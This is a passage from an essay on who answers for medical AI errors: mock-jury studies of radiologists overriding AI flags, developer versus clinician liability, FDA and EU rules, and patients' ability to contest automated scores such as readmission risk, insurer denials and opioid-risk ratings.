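A different kind of case arises in radiology when software detects something the doctor has missed. A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* presented 1,334 American adults with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to a summary by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 50.0 percent held the radiologist liable when the software had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent did when the software had flagged it and the radiologist disagreed. For the cancer, the shares were 63.5 and 78.7 percent. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that missing what the AI caught could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

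Telling participants that half of the software's flags were false alarms reduced the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. That makes sense, because dismissing a flag is less careless if many flags are wrong. Without the false alarm rate, jurors see a misleading sample, since a radiologist may correctly dismiss hundreds of false alarms, but only the flag she wrongly dismissed ends up in court.

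The same group published a follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026. In the new story, a 50-year-old arrives in the emergency department with stroke symptoms. The software flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Staff then give the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and he suffers permanent brain damage. The researchers varied only whether the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's result, or twice, before and after seeing it.

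*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of the 142 participants who read about the single reading, or about 75 percent, sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read about two readings, 74 did, or 53 percent. The experiment can't show whether participants were impressed by the second look or by the radiologist having formed his own view first. It is also unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the software misses the problem, according to AJMC (2026).

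For a radiologist, these findings mean that overriding a flag is risky, but less so if she has read the scan on her own first and the court will hear about false alarms. She also has a legal reason to agree with the software, even when both are wrong. That adds to the danger of false confirmation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that false confirmation leads to errors in 5 to 30 percent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the software are. Doctors are least likely to notice these errors, and jurors may also punish them least.

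The formula for the action threshold shows how fear of a lawsuit can affect patients. Suppose a follow-up scan does 9 units of good for a patient with a bleed and 1 unit of harm for a patient without one. The patient's threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If missing a bleed would do the radiologist 10 units of expected legal harm, her own threshold is 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5 percent. Patients whose risk is between 5 and 10 percent will get a scan they would be better off without. If courts heard about the software's error rate and her expected legal harm fell by a third, roughly as in the 2025 study, her threshold would rise to 6 percent.

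Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, describes the pressure in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients suffer as a result, through anxiety and needless tests. The mock jurors did not hear a version of the stroke story in which deferring to the AI could do greater harm. If the flag had been a false alarm and the radiologist had deferred to it, a patient with a clot might have gone without the drug he needed.

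Reading every scan twice also uses up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. In the 2026 story, the second reading protected the radiologist but didn't help the patient, because the bleed went unnoticed either way. Hospitals should adopt double reading only if it finds more bleeds in practice.

These studies all used short written stories, without the competing expert witnesses of a real trial. The radiology and dosing experiments also asked participants to judge only the doctor's conduct, so they can't show whether jurors would rather blame the developer or the hospital if they could.

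### Doctors, developers and the FDA

One argument for holding clinicians responsible is that only they can decide what should be done for a particular patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that software can estimate what is wrong and outline what could be done, but that this decision takes someone who understands the patient's values and can respond to her suffering. They also regard rejecting an accurate tool without justification as a failure of responsibility. A more practical argument is that doctors have less reason to check the output if they know the developer will be held responsible for every mistake.

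The case for holding developers responsible is that, unlike doctors, they know what data the model learned from and how it performed in tests, and can correct an error for every hospital at once. Liability also gives developers a reason to keep looking for errors after the sale. But it could make them too cautious. A company that pays for every missed sepsis case but not for false alarms will be tempted to set the alarm threshold so low that nurses start ignoring the alarms.

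Radiologists seem divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and 41 percent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

Sharing is the better answer if it depends on what went wrong, rather than on a fixed split:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
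|---|---|
| The software makes more errors than its developer reported | The developer |
| The hospital used it on patients unlike those in the tests | The hospital |
| The doctor ignored something important that the patient told her | The doctor |
| The software made a known kind of error at the expected rate | Perhaps nobody |

A patient or a court needs access to the developer's records to apply this table. An EU directive covering products sold after December 9, 2026 will make claims over software easier to prove. It expressly treats software as a product and allows courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

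In the United States, the question came before the FDA in 2026, when the agency published a nonbinding discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice. The paper suggests rating a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed on October 19, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

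*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In an earlier round of comments, hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that manufacturers were responsible for monitoring AI devices and that many hospitals lacked the resources to do it, according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Group Management Association has also asked the US health department not to shift liability onto practices for technology that others developed, according to AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*.

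The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA, when rating the consequences of an error, to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This seems sensible, because a mistake that a doctor catches does no harm. But Green's objection to untested human oversight applies here too. If the mere presence of a reviewer lowered a device's risk rating, the FDA's rules would create a moral crumple zone, because the developer might need less evidence of safety while a doctor too busy to check took the blame.

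The developer may also be more than one company. Many generative AI-enabled medical devices rely on another firm's general-purpose model, which makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Under the FDA's proposal, the device maker would still have to demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness, reports Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA would then have one company to question, and that company would have a reason to demand information about the model from its supplier before building a medical product on it.

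The two sides in this dispute are partly arguing about different things. The FDA can hold developers accountable for testing and monitoring their devices, and the providers' argument about who is best equipped to do this is convincing. But the agency doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient, which is mostly a matter for state law and the courts. A doctor could still be sued even if the developer had met all its duties to the FDA.

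Utah's prescribing pilots show how these duties can separate. The state won't discipline a Doctronic clinician who merely lends her name to a renewal, but a patient harmed by that renewal could sue the company, and perhaps the clinician too, even if she never saw the request. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance that covers its AI. The insurance makes an injured patient more likely to get paid, but the patient would probably still have to prove that the software fell short of some standard of care, and it isn't obvious what that standard is. Software that makes fewer mistakes than an average doctor could still make one that no competent doctor would. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers comparing devices with a reference clinician, but Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this would fit with legal liability.

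### Should authority and responsibility go together?

A common principle is that people should be responsible for the decisions they have authority over, and only for those. The HAVEit engineers adopted a version of this for cars. The principle explains what was wrong in several of the hospital cases. The nurse in California faced discipline for a blood test she had no power to refuse by herself. By contrast, the people who set an alert's cut-off decide which patients a doctor hears about, but they usually don't have to justify their choice to the patients who score just below it.

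But the principle is too simple as a rule about liability. Judges in the United States and Britain have great authority, but people generally can't sue them for their rulings, even careless ones. A judge who could be sued might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. Judges are still accountable, because they have to give reasons and higher courts can overturn their rulings.

Liability can also go to someone with no authority over the decision. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on those vaccines, without requiring them to show that anyone was at fault. A similar fund could cover the last row of the table, where the software makes a known kind of error at the expected rate. Patients who benefit from a good tool would in effect insure the few it harms. However, developers might take less care unless the contributions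 rose with the number of injuries their products caused.

Authority should come with accountability, because people who decide for others owe them an explanation. Blame should depend on control and knowledge, which the person with formal authority may not have. The duty to pay compensation can fall wherever it best prevents harm and ensures that injured people are paid.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that responsibility can't pass to a system incapable of moral judgment. They are right about current software, so responsibility has to stay with people, but it doesn't follow that a person must approve each act. Utah lets Doctronic's software authorise a prescription renewal, and a pharmacist may then dispense the drug. The software has authority in that limited sense, much as a traffic light does, and the company and the state answer for what it authorises.

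This arrangement works only if the company can meet the obligations of an actor under Bovens's definition. It must keep records that let it explain why a particular patient got a particular drug. Citing the model's 91 percent accuracy would not explain that. The company must also face consequences, such as fines, large enough to make it test the next version properly or withdraw the current one. If it can't explain an action like the fivefold dose, it shouldn't let its software take that action without a person who can explain it.

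Some of what people want from responsibility will still be missing. A doctor who has harmed a patient can sit down with her, understand what she has lost and feel remorse. A company can send someone to apologise, but that person may have had nothing to do with the decision. This hardly matters for an acne cream, but for a drug that could kill the patient it is a serious reason to keep a doctor involved, even if the doctor makes no fewer mistakes.

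A start-up may also go bankrupt, and then it can't explain its software's decisions or pay for the harm they caused. The only people left to sue may be the clinicians whose names are on the prescriptions. A state that allows software to prescribe should therefore require insurance that still covers past patients after the company closes, and a copy of the records that someone else can read.

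## The right to challenge a decision

A patient who thinks software got her case wrong needs evidence to get the decision changed, and such records can provide it. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered by someone who can change it. A hospital can be accountable to a regulator without offering contestability, since the regulator may fine the hospital without changing the decision in the patient's case.

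Suppose Nadia, who is 70, is going home after treatment for heart failure. Her hospital sends a nurse to visit patients whom its software classes as likely to return within 30 days. The software classes Nadia as unlikely to return, so she gets no visits.

The hospital could explain this result to Nadia, but understanding it wouldn't bring her any closer to a visit. A doctor could override the software, but Nadia would depend on the doctor noticing the mistake. The hospital could also offer recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. For example, a bank might tell a rejected borrower that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Recourse wouldn't help Nadia, because she would presumably need another emergency admission to qualify, and she wants to show that the software is wrong about her now.

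Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which takes the decision to be correct and tells people how to change the facts, from contestability, which starts from the suspicion that the decision is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the two sides in a challenge are adversaries, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors. They also separate evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. Nadia needs only the first kind to get a person to look at her case.

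### What a patient needs to know

A bare right to say "I disagree" is empty, argue Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*. They list 13 pieces of information that a patient may need to challenge a diagnosis, under four headings:

- Her data: which types the system used, and where they came from.
- Bias: what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled those data, and which biases anyone tested for.
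- Performance: how accurate the system is, how testers measured this, which inputs mattered most in her case, what the alternative diagnoses were, and what would lead to a new assessment.
- Division of labour: what the software did, what the staff did, and who is responsible.

Hospitals wouldn't have to give all this information to everyone. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so hospitals would only have to tell every patient that AI advice played a part. Developers and hospitals would have to keep the rest ready in case a patient asks, and staff would have to be able to help her understand it.

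Most of the list concerns how people built, tested and used the system, so a hospital can supply that information even if the model is opaque. The exception is the request for the most important inputs. Ploug and Holm treat this as a weak demand, but the answer may be no more informative than a heat map of a scan.

Even the legal duty to tell patients about the use of AI is far from universal. Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The EU's AI Act has required it since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. That rule doesn't cover a risk score that only staff see, so Nadia might not be told about hers and would then be unable to challenge it.

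### Refusing an AI diagnosis

Ploug and Holm have also defended a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. They argue that physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems may be biased and are hard to understand, and that a patient may have rational worries about what AI will do to health care and society.

The first reason supports a right to talk to a doctor, which a patient can have even if software reads her scan. The second is weak when a system has done well in good trials. The third would put doctors in the odd position of judging whether a patient's views about the future are rational. Basing the right to refuse AI on autonomy would be simpler. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons without having to prove her religion true, and she could refuse AI on the same terms.

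A right based on autonomy still has limits, because using it may burden other patients. That burden is sometimes small. If 5 in every 100 women in the AI group of Sweden's breast screening trial had insisted on ordinary double reading, radiologists would have done about 4 percent more readings for that group. In a clinic with no radiologist, a woman who refused the AI reading could be left with no reading at all. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* describes the right as meaningful "only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists."

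According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients in the UK can legally refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples.

A second opinion may be easier to provide. Ploug and Holm (2022) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that patients should have a right to one, though it need not come from a physician. It could come from a second AI system, which would be cheap and would help most when it disagreed with the first.

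### Why an explanation is weak evidence

Researchers often say that explaining an AI decision lets people challenge it. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this claim on three common explanation methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed the result. LIME estimates whether each fact about the person raised or lowered their score, using a simple formula that approximates the model for similar cases. An anchor is a condition, such as "lives with family", that nearly always leads to the same result for similar people.

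Suppose the hospital tells Nadia that she would have got a nurse if she had been 71. She replies that a year shouldn't matter. If she is right, the software is wrong either about her or about the same patient at 71, but she can't tell which. LIME might show that earlier hospital stays *lowered* her estimated risk, which also looks like a mistake. But the estimates could be slightly off for patients like her without putting any of them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

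Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when the person's intuition is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, as nearly every model does. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a bank may have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign for a loan.

The argument covers challenges to a decision's accuracy and deliberately leaves out challenges to its fairness, for which a counterfactual can be strong evidence. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think he has good grounds to demand a review. But he has to receive that particular counterfactual, and the company may prefer to tell him about his lack of experience. A model might also reject a white woman and a black man but accept a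 white man with the same record, so someone has to test combinations of characteristics too. With k characteristics there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to change, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own what-if questions to the model. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. A case worker would help people choose what to ask. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, software predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not have made this prediction if he ate meat. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so the link to fatigue makes sense, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. He needs to know all this to use the explanation, and many patients would not know it.

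### Better grounds, and two models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the data. If Nadia's record leaves out two earlier admissions, the hospital can correct it and run the software again. She can find such a mistake without understanding the model, but she needs to see her record. Huang and Grote likewise conclude that asking people to check their records is a much better way to find errors than sending them counterfactuals.

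A person can also bring evidence the software didn't have, as the patient with the itchy mole did. Nadia might point out that her husband, who used to manage her tablets, has just died. The software's output may have been right given its inputs, but the hospital should still change the decision.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but differ about particular people. Suppose Nadia's hospital trained two models on the same records and tested both on 1,000 past patients:

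| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Model A wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models are right for 90 percent of patients, so the hospital had no reason to prefer either. It installed model A. Model A predicts that Nadia will stay out of hospital, and model B predicts that she will return. The models agreed on 900 of the 1,000 test patients and were right for 850 of those, or 94 percent. They disagreed on the other 100, and each was right for 50. So for patients like Nadia, on whom the models disagree, model A is right only half the time. Nadia could not learn this from the hospital's statement that its software is 90 percent accurate.

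Freiesleben and colleagues extend the idea to many models. Suppose the hospital trains ten, and three of them would send Nadia a nurse. If her data justify a visit, seven models are wrong, and if they don't, three are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. This doesn't mean there is a 30 percent chance the hospital's decision is wrong, because the seven models that wouldn't send a nurse may be correct.

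For the same reason, Freiesleben and colleagues go too far when they treat disagreement between models as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Model B is no better than model A, so its answer can't show that Nadia should have a nurse. The disagreement shows that the software can't settle her case, which is an excellent reason for a person to review it. The hospital must also choose the extra models at random, without looking at her data, or it could pick ones that agree with model A.

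Training several models costs money, and answering what-if questions may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this but argue that the right to contest could become meaningless without the evidence these methods provide. They doubt that an organisation that can't provide it should automate the decision at all.

### What EU law gives people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. Automated decisions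 that use health data face stricter conditions.

These rights give patients less than they seem to. Nobody has to act on the patient's point of view, and a request for human intervention isn't a request for a different result, as *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* points out. A reviewer could satisfy the right to intervention by looking at Nadia's file and agreeing with the software.

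The word "solely" creates a bigger problem, because an organisation could escape Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to give her a proper explanation, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

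The ruling concerned credit, but hospitals and insurers use scores in similar ways. The test under SCHUFA is how people use a score in practice, which is a better test than whether a person's name is on the decision. At San Diego, nurses passed on only about 55 percent of the sepsis alerts to a physician, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on the score. It would be much easier to argue this if doctors at a European insurer signed refusals in batches, as ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors did.

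In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

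The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, poor grounds for a challenge. But the court also treated the explanation as a way for people to use their right to contest a decision, so a lawyer could argue that an explanation that doesn't help them do so is inadequate. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument for giving people what-if access and telling them when equally good models disagree, though the ruling doesn't require either.

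Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects someone and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to review the decision. The right covers only the uses in one of the Act's two lists, such as emergency triage, eligibility for public health services and the pricing of health insurance. Most diagnostic software isn't on that list and is high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient with a wrong AI diagnosis generally can't rely on Article 86.

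Lawmakers worked on both laws in 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people may not be able to make much use of it before then.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also proposed a rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR that would make automated decisions easier to justify. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on October 21. Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two could negotiate, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

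### When an insurer refuses to pay

An American health insurer's refusal to pay often decides whether a patient gets care. These refusals are a hard case for contestability because the software usually only makes a prediction, the insurer says that a person decides, and the patient may be too ill to argue.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving the hospital. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing home to recover. According to a lawsuit his family joined, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. The family paid more than $10,000 a month until he died the following year. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide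 for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The patients may therefore win without proving that the tool was inaccurate, if they can show that it made decisions the contract assigned to people.

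The lawsuit also alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90 percent, because more than nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. But it says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, which would be two of every 1,000 people with a refusal. Their success is very weak evidence of how often the other 998 refusals were wrong.

Figures for the whole industry raise the same difficulty. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the federal insurance for older people. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance under these plans, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. The same reversal rate is consistent with about 140 mistakes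 if 5 percent of the other 883 refusals were also wrong, or about 540 if half of them were.

People probably appeal when they have a strong case or a persistent doctor, which pushes the reversal rate up. A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. But an upheld refusal can also be wrong. The figures don't show which refusals involved AI.

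Checking a random sample of refusals avoids most of these problems. For a 2022 report, inspectors at the US health department had experts re-examine a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82 percent, but 13 percent of 3.2 million would still be about 416,000 wrongly refused requests a year. The sample came from one week in 2019, so someone needs to repeat the check for insurers that now use AI.

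Several states have tried to protect patients by letting only clinicians refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. An insurer may use AI, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on group data. The law gives patients a qualified person to argue with, but it does less to ensure that this person has read the file. The doctors in the Cigna case were also licensed. The law wouldn't have helped Lokken either, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which must follow a broadly similar federal rule.

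Medicare itself began using AI in this way in January 2026. Its pilot, called WISeR, operates in six states and covers about a dozen types of treatment that the government thinks doctors overuse, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Technology companies screen requests with AI, and a clinician must review any request a company wants to deny. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to deny requests, although Medicare also adjusts their pay for quality.

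A doctor can resubmit a rejected request as often as she likes, but she can't formally appeal until she has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. If she won't risk going unpaid, her patient has nothing to appeal, and a patient who then gives up won't appear in the appeal figures. Medicare could find such patients by checking a random sample of rejected requests and following up on what happened.

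### When staff believe the score and not the patient

A patient's challenge can also fail because staff don't believe her. Clinicians and pharmacists in much of the United States use NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition, whom a hospital discharged because of her high score. Staff didn't give her a chance to explain. It later turned out that the score had counted medicine prescribed for her pet.

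She had the best kind of evidence by the standards of Freiesleben and colleagues, a mistake in the data that anyone could check, but she couldn't use it because the score had already made her seem unreliable. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads people to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a risk score can have the same effect, since clinicians use it to judge whether the patient is trustworthy.

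Some people lie to get opioids, and the drugs have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, so doctors can't believe every patient. But a patient might explain that her score is high because she lives far from a pharmacy or because several specialists are treating her. A doctor who dismisses that explanation because the score is high is using the same evidence twice. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which 20 percent of the patients flagged for apparently collecting prescriptions from several doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

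Clinicians have their own reasons to side with the score, since a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks legal trouble and even her licence. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*, suggest that physicians should have a professional duty to guard against letting a system's output overshadow what patients tell them. Training may help, but this duty will be weak as long as doctors can lose their careers for wrongly prescribing opioids but not for wrongly refusing them.

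Hospitals could sort what a patient says by whether staff can check it. If she says that a prescription was for her dog, the hospital should confirm this with the vet before it acts on the score. Her pain is harder to check, but NarxCare doesn't measure pain, so a high score is no reason to doubt her report of it. In radiology, as Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept, a patient's account may matter less, because the scan contains most of the evidence.

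### A condition of authority, or a remedy?

Some people think nobody has the authority to impose a decision on a person who can't challenge it. One reason is that the affected person often knows the missing fact, as the woman with the pet did. Raz's account also supports this view, because an authority that can't learn when it has misjudged people will serve them badly. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly doubt that decisions should be automated when people can't effectively contest them.

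On the other view, the right to challenge a decision is only a remedy. Whether a doctor may act depends on her evidence, her licence and the patient's consent at the time, and a later appeal can't change that. A correct prescription is still legitimate even if the clinic has no complaints office. Some decisions also have to be final. The judgments of a country's highest court have more authority than those of lower courts, even though nobody can appeal against them.

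An emergency tests both views. Suppose a man arrives at a hospital alone and unconscious after a stroke. Software reports a blocked artery and no bleeding, and the doctor has a few minutes to decide whether to give a drug that dissolves clots. If the software has missed a bleed, the drug may kill him, and she can't withdraw it once she has given it.

If the patient had to be able to challenge the decision before treatment, the clinician could never treat him, and he would probably lose a treatment he would have wanted. So the ability to challenge a decision can't be a condition of every act. But a right to challenge the decision only afterwards gives him very little, because a remedy is worth least when the harm is permanent. If the drug kills him, an appeal can bring his family an explanation and perhaps compensation.

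The doctor can't do much to challenge the output on his behalf, either. Pozzi and van den Hoven point out that a physician under time pressure often has no independent way to check a system's output, and so can't justify departing from it. They conclude that designers share responsibility for giving her an environment where she can still think critically. Here, that might mean showing her the scan beside the result, along with how often the software misses a bleed.

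People can still challenge the protocol the doctor follows, even before the man falls ill. A hospital can publish the protocol and its test results, let patients' groups and outside doctors object to them, and respect patients' advance refusals. After a death, it can show the family the records, and it can change the protocol if the records reveal a fault. With these safeguards, the doctor's authority rests on a rule that others could have changed, though the man himself may never get the chance to object. If the hospital kept the protocol secret and ignored every complaint, she might still be right to treat him that night, but the hospital would have a much weaker claim to keep using the software.

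When there is time, the person affected by a decision should be able to object before it takes effect. Medicare Advantage patients in nursing homes normally get at least two days' notice before their plan stops paying, and they can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision. But a patient who loses may have to pay for the days she stayed while waiting, which discourages appeals. The insurer could cover those days whatever the result, because paying for a short stay is a smaller harm than the broken hip a patient may suffer if she goes home before she can walk safely.
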